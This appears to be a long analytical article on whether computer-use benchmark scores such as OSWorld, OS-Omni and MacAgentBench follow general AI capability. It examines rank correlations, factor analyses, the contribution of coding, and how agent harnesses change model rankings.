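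The web benchmarks agree less with the arena. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats both Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena but loses to both on each web benchmark, so the arena's correlation is 0.2 with WebVoyager and 0.4 with Online-Mind2Web. The same ranks give OSWorld a correlation of 0.4 with WebVoyager and 0.8 with Online-Mind2Web. All of these figures are weak evidence, because with four agents two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

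The largest reversal involves CoAct-1, an agentic framework that builds on o3 and can write code as well as click. It solved 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified, compared with 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it came fifth in the arena, where users judged 41.8% of its attempts correct, compared with 52.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OSWorld suits such an agent because code can replace much of the clicking in many OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 did well on technical work but often used a coding tool when the ordinary interface would have worked better.

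But the comparison is biased. Users judged the agents from screen recordings, which may not show a failed tool call, and Wang and colleagues had removed tasks that did not suit a graphical interface. CoAct-1 also received only 110 votes. The rankings agree better without it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenCUA-32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B are in the same order in the arena as on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps.

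To see whether the choice of tasks affects the ranking, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that did not, then checked the result by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both sets, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents overfit to narrow benchmarks. It could also mean that UI-TARS-1.5 is better at that kind of work.

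Votes also contain errors. When three people independently judged the same 100 attempts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These values are for single judgments, so they are too low to use in the attenuation formula for ratings that average hundreds of votes. They also don't measure whether users judge agents by the same criteria as an automatic check uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher share of correct attempts than Claude Sonnet 4 (52.3% against 52.0%) but a lower rating, and users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but made sensible progress.

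### The same models on six platforms

The arena changed the tasks, the judges and the form of the score at once. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) better isolates the effect of the platform. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 tasks that combine a desktop with an Android phone. All nine models worked from screenshots and had up to 300 steps for each single-platform task. Scripts checked the final state. The tasks took people an average of 67.5 steps, compared with 15 on the first OSWorld.

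Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks to make each platform about equally hard. They seem to have succeeded for people, whose success rates ranged only from 72.6% to 79.8% across the six platforms. The models' results vary much more. The table leaves out two small Qwen models that solved almost no tasks on any platform.

| Model | Linux | Web | Windows | macOS | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
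| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 81.3% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 87.5% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 81.3% | 41.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
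| Rank correlation with Linux | – | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two small models are last or nearly last everywhere, so including them raises every correlation, to 0.97 for the web and about 0.8 for both phone platforms. The three strongest models rank in reverse order on both phone platforms compared with Linux. Gemini 4 Argon leads on Linux and comes third on Android and iOS, while Claude Opus 5.5 does the opposite. The web tasks run in a browser on the same Linux desktop, which makes the close match between Linux and the web less surprising.

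Some of the disagreement must come from chance, since a single task is worth 2.1 points. If we treat the 48 tasks as a random sample, the seven models' scores have a reliability of about 0.97 on Linux and 0.80 on iOS. By the attenuation formula, perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of about 0.88. The observed Pearson correlation is 0.56, or 0.64 after correcting for these errors. This suggests a real difference between the platforms, but seven models are too few to be sure, as the approximate 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.3 to 0.9.

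Shen and colleagues suggest that each platform has conventions an agent must learn. For example, changing a calendar entry may take a simple dialog on a desktop but a set of spinning wheels and an on-screen keyboard on a phone. Their experiment doesn't show whether training on those conventions would close the gap. Skill seems to carry over partly from one operating system to another. Epoch AI notes evidence that training on data from a second system improves a model's results on the first, but also that a model trained on only one system does worse on another than a model trained directly on that other system.

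OSWorld tests only Linux, which limits what its results can show about other operating systems. On OS-Omni's Linux tasks, the three strongest models all beat the human success rate of 74.6%. But the best model is still 25.6 points below people on macOS and 33.5 points below them on iOS. A general index that predicts OSWorld scores well may be much worse at predicting phone scores.

Even the overall winner on OS-Omni depends on how the tasks are weighted. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 of the 300 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200. But Shen and colleagues also report an average that gives the 12 combined desktop-and-phone tasks the same weight as each platform's 48 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved ten of those 12 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, so Claude Opus 5.5 leads on this average, 68.5% to 66.1%.

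## Computer use in factor analyses of benchmark scores

Factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks, whereas a correlation compares only two benchmarks at a time. If computer use follows general capability, OSWorld scores should depend on the same dimension as scores on mathematics and science tests. If interface training adds a separate ability, OSWorld scores should also depend on another dimension that matters little for those tests.

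Studies of language models usually find a strong general factor, a single dimension that explains most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites an analysis of 591 models and 12 benchmarks in which one factor explained 85% of the variation. But those benchmarks were text-only, so the result doesn't show whether computer-use scores follow the same factor.

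### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks correlate with one another, so a factor analysis of their scores produces a general factor. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks in a set where each pair had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. Epoch AI gives the size of this set as 17 benchmarks in its summary and 15 in its analysis note.

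Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, to see whether tests of the same subject agree more. The summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, but the analysis note reverses the figures. The summary is probably right, since tests of the same subject ought to agree more. The gap is only 0.11, so two benchmarks can rank models in much the same order even when they test different subjects.

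None of the four categories is for computer use, and Epoch AI doesn't name the benchmarks in its text, so it is unclear whether the set includes OSWorld. OSWorld could easily have been excluded, because many models have no OSWorld result. The minimum of five shared models is also low, since two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

Correlations with the ECI were higher, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI expected this because each of these benchmarks is also an input to the index, though the 0.46 shows that an input can still rank models quite differently from the index. The 0.86 for OSWorld-Verified in the twelve-model example is slightly below the median, so OSWorld-Verified looks like a fairly ordinary benchmark in this comparison. However, newer models had higher scores on both measures in that example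 too.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis finds the dimensions behind a table of correlations. It usually begins by rescaling each benchmark so that 0 is the average score and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until no variation remains.

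Suppose four benchmarks test mathematics, science, coding and computer use. The correlation is 0.8 between mathematics and science, 0.8 between coding and computer use, and 0.6 between every other pair. These invented correlations give the following two main components.

| Component | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Computer use | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
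| Second | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |

The first component measures a model's overall level, and the second measures whether the model is better at coding and computer use or at mathematics and science, relative to that level. A model one standard deviation above average on everything scores 2 on the first component and 0 on the second. A model one standard deviation above average on coding and computer use, and one below on mathematics and science, scores 0 on the first and 2 on the second.

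All four correlations between the two pairs are positive, so models that do well on one pair tend to do well on the other. The minus signs therefore do not mean that models good at coding are bad at mathematics. When the first component has only positive weights, every later one must have weights of both signs to be orthogonal to it. A negative weight on a benchmark means that models scoring high on the component tend to do worse on that benchmark than their overall level would suggest.

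A large weight can also matter less than it seems, because the share of a benchmark's variation that a component explains equals the component's variance times the square of the weight. In the example, the two weights have the same size, but the components' variances are 3.0 and 0.6. The first component therefore explains 3.0 × 0.25 = 75% of the variation in computer-use scores, and the second explains 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%.

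### A component that separates Claude from OpenAI's models

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the ECI. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. As in the ECI, it used each model's highest score across reasoning settings.

The first component explained about half the variation. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights made up 80% of its total squared weight. Their weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests research-level mathematics. Epoch AI interprets this component as general capability because all twelve weights are positive and fairly similar. OSWorld is not among the twelve, so its weight can be no more than about 0.19.

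OSWorld has a much larger weight on the second component. The table lists the seven benchmarks that carry just over 80% of that component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks through the graphical interface | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks on Linux | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game by writing code | 0.33 |
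| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will roll | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI's author first described the component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague looked at the same list and said, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on the component are two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both score low even though GPT-5 is far more capable, so the component doesn't measure general capability.

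This fits XLANG Lab's July 2025 results, in which Claude Sonnet 4 solved far more OSWorld tasks than o3 despite having a lower ECI. Two of the three negative weights belong to visual tests, even though an agent that works from screenshots needs vision. Models that did well on OSWorld relative to their overall level tended to do worse than expected on a test that uses videos and on one that uses pictures of rolling balls. Reading a screen and clicking in the right place may therefore be a fairly specialised skill that a model does not acquire just by getting better at vision in general.

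The weights also give a rough idea of how much each component matters for OSWorld. Its squared weight is 0.12 (0.35²) on the Claude component and 0.036 (0.19²) on the general component, a ratio of about 3.4. Since the general component explains about half of all variation, it would explain more of OSWorld than the Claude component does only if the Claude component accounts for less than about 15% of all variation. The Claude component is weak enough that this may well be true. Even then, OSWorld would depend on it much more than GPQA Diamond does, which has a weight of 0.30 on the general component and between −0.26 and 0.26 on the Claude component.

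### Why the Claude component is weak evidence

Epoch AI calls the Claude component borderline significant. Components can look large by chance even in random data, so Epoch AI generated random data of the same shape and compared its components with the real ones. The general component was far larger than its random counterpart, the Claude component was near the limit of what chance would produce, and the rest were no larger than those in the random data.

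The missing scores are another problem. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these five are likely to include other Claude models. If only a few Claude models had real OSWorld results, the method would have copied those results to the others, making the whole family look better at computer use. The filled-in scores can also create correlations that random data would lack, so the comparison with chance may be too favourable to the Claude component.

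Epoch AI doesn't say how many models had real OSWorld scores, but the number was probably small. Of the twelve models in the earlier example, only o3 and three Claude models had come out by the end of 2025. With so few results, a component that gives OSWorld a large weight is almost certain to separate Claude from OpenAI models. A few good computer-use results from other companies might have changed that component considerably.

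OSWorld's low weight on general capability may also have a technical explanation, so it doesn't prove that computer use was unrelated to general capability. Epoch AI's description of the method doesn't mention rescaling the benchmarks to equal variation. Without rescaling, a benchmark with a narrow range of scores gets a low weight even if it follows general capability perfectly, and filling in missing scores with averages narrows the range further.

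Besides the statistics, Epoch AI notes that the component matches what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, and takes it as a small piece of evidence that developers can improve some abilities without improving all the others equally.

### Predicting missing scores from two factors

Hiding some scores and predicting them is a stricter test of a few-factor explanation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 2,604 of the 11,172 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 23.3%. Most scores came from release announcements and other developer documents, but the paper is inconsistent about how many came from the model's own developer, putting the share at about half in one passage and about four in five in another.

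Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their method BenchPress. It first applies the logit transformation, log(s / (100 − s)), to each percentage score *s*. This is the inverse of the logistic function in the ECI, and it spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. After rescaling the benchmarks, BenchPress predicts

score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The model offset is higher for models that do well in general, and the benchmark offset accounts for differences between the benchmarks' average scores. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. If u₂ measured interface skill, OSWorld would have a large v₂ and a mathematics test would have one close to zero. The method doesn't assign meanings to the factors in advance. It fits all these numbers to the known scores, with a penalty on large values of *u* and *v*.

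BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 percentage points on hidden scores, compared with 10.0 points for predicting each benchmark's average. It also put pairs of models in the right order 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when their scores were at least five points apart. With an updated table from August 2026, covering 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

The evidence for two factors comes from two checks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors in a related method and found that two gave the lowest prediction error. More factors made the predictions worse, presumably because the method began to fit noise. For the second check, they used smaller tables in which every model had a score on every benchmark.

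| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one component | Explained by two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because six models can differ along at most five dimensions once the averages are subtracted. The two largest components must therefore explain at least 40% of the variation, whatever the data. Complete tables also exist only for the benchmarks that developers report most often, which may be one reason why a single component explains much more of the variation here than the half that Epoch AI found in a broader set of benchmarks with missing scores.

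### OSWorld in the BenchPress data

OSWorld is one of 26 benchmarks for agents and tool use in the table. Some weaknesses in the data matter especially for computer use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each family of benchmarks one column and fill gaps with scores from other versions on the same scale, so the OSWorld column may mix scores from the original OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified. They record settings such as reasoning effort and harness for each score, but their list doesn't include the step budget.

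Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled the gaps in their table with predictions and then extracted its components. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first component, between 0.042 and 0.097. If the weights were equal, each would be 0.087. OSWorld therefore contributes at least about half as much to general capability as an average benchmark does. In Epoch AI's analysis, its contribution could have been close to zero.

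But more than three quarters of the table consists of predictions from a model with only a few factors, and such predictions are bound to produce a strong general component. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked the real scores separately and found that, for 131 of the 133 benchmarks, they correlated positively with the AI models' values on the general component.

The next component partly repeats the Claude pattern. Four of its five highest models are Claude models, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4) were also in Epoch AI's top five. But OSWorld is not among the five benchmarks at either end. Benchmarks of coding and long documents are at the Claude end, and benchmarks of competition mathematics and web search are at the other. Only two of the five lowest models come from OpenAI, and most of the rest are very small models from other companies.

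The larger dataset supports the idea that Claude models of 2024 and 2025 had an unusual profile, but not that computer use was its main feature. The component may also reflect the age of the tests. Older coding benchmarks such as BigCodeBench and MBPP+ are at the Claude end, and mathematics contests from 2026 are at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention another explanation, based on other researchers' work, that such a factor can reflect how much developers trained a model on the kind of task a benchmark measures.

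The median error of 4.6 points covers all the benchmarks together, so it doesn't show how well BenchPress predicts OSWorld. Predictions are usually worse for benchmarks with widely varying scores, such as OSWorld-Verified. They are better for benchmarks that correlate strongly with another benchmark, as OSWorld almost certainly does. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough shared models to compare, only five had no correlation of at least 0.85, in either direction, with another benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list the five, and OSWorld isn't one of them.

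Such a neighbour can easily turn up by chance, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. If a benchmark were compared with 20 unrelated ones, each across five models, at least one correlation would reach 0.85 in absolute value about three quarters of the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that the 0.99 correlation in their data between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, comes from only five strong models.

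A median error can also hide large errors for models that developers trained differently, and in computer use those are the interesting cases. The straight line from the earlier example predicts OSWorld-Verified scores from the ECI with a median error of 7 points across the twelve models. That is not much worse than BenchPress, although the comparison favors the line because it was fitted to the same twelve scores. But the line's error for o3 is 34 points.

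Some of the models in that example were hard to predict. In one test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' scores and a few of each new model's own. With five of its own scores known, the median model had an error of 4.8 points. The error was 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.9 for o3, 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest of all 27. These errors cover every benchmark on which the models had scores, so they suggest that the models have unusual score profiles but don't show that computer use is the cause.

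The predictions are too imprecise for choosing between current models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time. These ranges are about 27 points wide, and two current models usually differ by much less than that on OSWorld-Verified.

### Which tests add information

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used BenchPress to find which benchmarks best predict the rest. They started with none and repeatedly added the one that reduced the error most. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which test knowledge, reasoning and competitive programming. The median error across each model's public results was 3.9 points when these five scores were known. None of their sets of ten for predicting scores included a computer-use benchmark.

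Computer use could still involve a separate skill. A benchmark that measures such a skill may be a poor choice here because it does little to predict scores on the other 132. When the aim was to rank models correctly instead of predicting their scores, the fifth choice was ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding in professional software. Adding it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 85.6% to 86.3%.

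The gain is small, and at least some of it may be automatic. Once a benchmark is added to the set, its own scores count as known and all its pairs are in the right order, so adding even a benchmark unrelated to the others would raise the total a little. But the procedure chose ScreenSpot-Pro over more than a hundred alternatives with the same advantage, including OSWorld. This hints that models differ in grounding in ways that reasoning tests don't capture, though the automatic gain would also be larger for benchmarks with more reported scores.

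### Models with several skills

The ECI formula can also take more than one skill per model. With two skills, C₁ and C₂, it becomes

score = σ(a₁ × C₁ + a₂ × C₂ − D),

where a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's loadings, which say how much each skill counts. Suppose that model A has a general ability of 2.5 and an interface skill of 0.5, while model B has 2.2 and 1.5. All the values here are invented.

| Benchmark | Loading on general ability | Loading on interface skill | Difficulty D | Model A | Model B |
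|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Desktop tasks | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 35.4% | 52.5% |

The one-skill formula can't produce a reversal like the one between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which one model scores higher on reasoning and the other on desktop tasks.

But loadings don't show what the skills really are. We could replace general ability in this example with a new skill equal to general ability plus interface skill, which would be 3.0 for model A and 3.7 for model B. The desktop benchmark would then depend only on the new skill, with a loading of 1. The reasoning benchmark would have a loading of 2 on the new skill and −2 on interface skill, and every predicted score would stay the same. So desktop work can be described as either a combination of two skills or a single skill.

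Researchers have to choose between such descriptions by adding assumptions, such as that no loading is negative. This assumption would rule out the second description in the example, but it doesn't always leave only one description. More skills allow more possible descriptions, and a table with few scores per model does little to narrow them down. A high OSWorld loading on one axis is therefore not enough to establish that computer use is a separate ability.

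The formula also assumes that one skill can make up for another. Model A could match model B on desktop tasks by raising its general ability from 2.5 to 3.2 without improving its interface skill. This is realistic if better reasoning helps an agent notice a wrong click and try again, or find a keyboard shortcut, but not if the agent can't hit the right button on any attempt.

### Why general tests can fail or succeed at predicting agent scores

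Two studies of other agent benchmarks seem to contradict each other on whether ordinary tests predict how well a model works as an agent. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studied base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It compared their scores on three common tests (MMLU for knowledge, EvalPlus for coding and GSM8K for mathematics) with the scores of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark.

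All three correlated only weakly with SWE-bench Verified. For example, six models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU but differed by 30 points on agent tasks. The comparison included LongCat-Flash, Seed-1.6-Thinking, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B.

The correlation is weak at least partly because the six models' MMLU scores fall in a narrow range. MMLU might still separate these models from much weaker ones, which would probably be worse agents too. The weak correlation shows that MMLU can't rank strong models as agents, but knowledge may still matter.

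Qin and colleagues built a more suitable test from records of successful agent sessions. They gave a base model the first steps of a session and asked it to choose the best next plan or write the next command. They tested 14 base models, including five from Alibaba or ByteDance, two from DeepSeek, two from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K2, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Scores on this test correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified. But some of the test's questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which was drawn from the same collection of software bugs as SWE-bench Verified, so the correlation may partly reflect similar material.

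Models of about the same size had very different scores. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B on the software questions, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout. Qin and colleagues suggest that the gaps come mainly from whether developers included agent-related material in the early training. They didn't test this by training models with and without such material, so other differences between the companies' methods could also explain the gaps.

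Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much better predictions from ordinary tests. They searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks for a small set that would predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal, SWT-Bench (in which agents write software tests) and GAIA (whose questions require research and tools).

Song and colleagues' method checks each question separately. A question is useful if the models that answer it correctly tend to be the better agents, or consistently the worse ones. The method also favours questions that capture the main differences between models across the whole pool. It then weights the selected questions to best reproduce the agent scores. To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its score using what they had learned from the others.

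The average error was under 4 points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the method cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. It put about 85% of the pairs of models in the right order, so roughly 14 of the 91 pairs were wrong. With only 14 models, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.80 is roughly 0.47 to 0.93.

The two results can both be true, because models with the same total score can differ on the questions that matter for agent performance. Suppose two models each answer 870 of 1,000 questions correctly. On 50 questions that require planning, one gets 45 right and the other gets 20, but the second makes up for it on easier factual questions. Their totals can't predict which model is the better agent. Song and colleagues' method could pick out the 50 planning questions and use only those.

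Song and colleagues also tested the same models on both sides of the comparison, whereas Qin and colleagues tested base models before later training and finished models after it. That training can add agent skills that the earlier test could not detect. Three separate tests, each with its own total score, also provide far less information than 19 benchmarks from which questions can be freely chosen.

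Neither study included a desktop benchmark among the agent tasks it tried to predict. The closest material in Song and colleagues' question pool is VisualWebBench, which has 1,536 questions about web pages. Such questions can test whether a model understands a page, but not whether it can carry out a long series of clicks and recover from mistakes. The method's success with software agents is a reason to try it on OSWorld, but models differ in how much interface training they have had, and the method can detect that difference only if some questions in the pool depend on that training.

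## Coding ability and computer use

Coding and computer-use scores could rise together for three reasons. An agent can finish some desktop tasks by writing code instead of clicking, so a better programmer may score higher without getting better at using a mouse. Both kinds of work also require planning, checking results and recovering from errors, and a model may learn these skills in one and use them in the other. Finally, developers may train their models for both.

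These explanations predict different results. If models are just writing code instead of clicking, a model that gets better at coding should improve on spreadsheet tasks but not on tasks that can only be done through the interface. If coding skills carry over to computer use, it should improve on both. If the scores rise together only because developers train for both coding and computer use, a model trained only on code would improve little on tasks that need the interface.

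### Desktop tasks that code can solve

In its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI judged how far an agent could avoid the graphical interface in each task. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where a user types text commands. In a further 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. Together these make up roughly 160 of the 361 tasks. The percentages reflect how often both reviewers agreed. Epoch AI did not measure how often models actually use the terminal or scripts in place of the interface.

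Some tasks require the terminal, such as one in which a user's word processor has frozen and the user wants to force it to quit from the command line. In other tasks, the terminal is optional. For example, an agent can install an extension in the code editor VS Code through its menus or with a single command.

The spreadsheet tasks show best how a script replaces clicking. In one of them, the agent must find every empty cell between B1 and E30 and copy into it whatever stands directly above. The range has 120 cells, and an agent working through the interface has to find the blanks and fill them, or know a spreadsheet trick that does it in bulk. An agent that prefers code needs the screen mainly to learn which file is open. It can then load the file in Python with openpyxl, a free package for editing spreadsheets, and run a loop such as this one:

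```python
for column in "BCDE":
    for row in range(2, 31):
        if sheet[f"{column}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{column}{row}"] = sheet[f"{column}{row - 1}"].value
```

The loop runs from top to bottom, so it also fills consecutive blanks correctly. The agent then saves the file and makes sure the open spreadsheet window shows the new version.

A model doesn't need a special coding tool to use code in computer tasks. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed openpyxl by itself for a task that asked it to collect contact details from several documents into a table, although its harness had no tool for running code. Ordinary clicks are often produced by code too. In the usual OSWorld setup, the model writes short Python programs that call pyautogui, a package that controls the mouse and keyboard. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that these programs can combine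 clicks with calls to any other library, so clicking agents and coding agents aren't clearly distinct.

*CUAWright* (2026) cites research that found recent frontier models increasingly favouring programmatic actions, even when their harness was built for clicking. If that is right, OSWorld is gradually becoming more of a coding test, and its correlation with coding benchmarks could rise for that reason alone.

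### How much code could contribute to a score

Suppose two models each solve 40% of the OSWorld tasks that need the interface, but one solves 90% of the tasks that scripts can help with and the other solves 50%. Their total scores would be 62.5% and 44.5%. Because the models are equally good at using the interface, the 18-point gap would come entirely from the tasks where scripts help.

Coding may explain many differences between models, but no model could have reached the top of the leaderboard with scripts alone. A score below 45%, such as o3's 23.0% or Claude Sonnet 4's 41.4%, could in principle come entirely from tasks where code helps. But Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so even if it solved every one of those tasks, it must also have solved about three quarters of the rest.

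An experiment with a single model gives a better idea of how much coding contributes. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld's office tasks in three versions of CoAct, a framework that can pass each part of a task to a clicking agent or a coding agent.

| Actions allowed | Score on OSWorld's office tasks |
|---|---|
| Code only | 55.62 |
| Clicks and typing only | 68.90 |
| Both | 77.58 |

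Code alone produced more than half of the total score, and adding code to clicks raised the score by almost 9 points. But code alone did worse than clicks alone, even on office work, which suits scripts unusually well. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* warns against concluding that coding agents can replace computer-use agents in general.

The leaderboard has a similar pair of results. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in a framework from the company Pointer that allows coding actions. These results are harder to interpret because Pointer's framework may help in other ways too, and Anthropic raised the same model to 78.5% by improving its own harness.

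Combining code with on-screen actions is a skill in itself. *CUAWright* also cites Fan and colleagues' finding that agents given programmatic tools don't necessarily use them well. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes a model that learned to combine the two. In one task, it used code to find the students in a payment spreadsheet who hadn't paid their tuition, then returned to the mail program and typed in their addresses. A model that is excellent at coding but doesn't recognise when to switch would gain less from its coding ability.

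### MacAgentBench

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to a command line affects a ranking of models. The benchmark has 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, made up of four variants of each of 169 original tasks. Fu and colleagues classify 18% of the tasks as involving only the graphical interface, 22% only the command line, and 60% both. Scripts check the final state of the machine, and every agent has up to 50 steps.

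Fu and colleagues ran eight general models in three harnesses. The simplest gives the model screenshots and has it control the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among a planner, a reviewer, a coder and a component that locates things on the screen, and can run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications. OpenClaw adds memory, web search and a library of prepared skills, which are instructions for using particular programs, often from the command line. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved on a single attempt.

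| Model | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.5% | 28.6% | 26.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

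With screenshots alone (first column), GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 19 points, but in OpenClaw (last column) it loses by 13. The tasks and the models are the same, so the reversal must come from what the harness lets a model do and how well each model uses it. A model working from screenshots has to read the screen and place its clicks correctly, while in OpenClaw it can often skip both if it knows the right command. Which company appears to have the better model for computer use therefore depends on which column is used to measure it.

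### What the prepared skills explain

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its skill library. To show this, they separated the tasks that a prepared skill covers from the tasks that no skill covers, leaving out unclear cases.

| Model | Skill available: screenshots | Skill available: OpenClaw | No skill: screenshots | No skill: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 89.4% | 16.2% | 45.6% |
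| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 77.9% | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 80.6% | 13.8% | 43.1% |

The conclusion fits the comparison between OpenClaw and AgentS3. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw beats AgentS3 by 5 points on tasks with an available skill and loses by 3 on tasks without one. But the conclusion doesn't explain why Claude does so much better in OpenClaw than with screenshots alone. Claude gains 33.5 points on tasks with a skill and 29.4 on tasks without one, so most of the improvement would remain without the skills.

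On tasks without a prepared skill, the harness lowers GPT-5.4's score from 45.6% to 33.8% but roughly triples the scores of Claude and Gemini. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reports that the harness "lost its edge completely" on these tasks, which is true for GPT-5.4 but not for Claude or Gemini.

Access to code is one likely reason, but the two larger harnesses change several things at once. AgentS3 has a separate component for finding the right place on the screen, which could help a model that clicks inaccurately even if it never runs code. Isolating the effect of code requires switching off only the coding tools, as *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* did with Kimi K2.6.

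### Whether the comparison is fair

The tasks themselves favour OpenClaw. By this reference's count, 15 of the 25 applications have a matching skill in OpenClaw's library. Several of these, such as GifGrep and SongSee, are command-line tools that few people would operate with a mouse. As a final check of the benchmark, Fu and colleagues ran every task with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and read the logs for scoring mistakes. This would have exposed scoring scripts that wrongly rejected OpenClaw's solutions, but it could have missed scripts that wrongly rejected solutions from agents that click through the interface.

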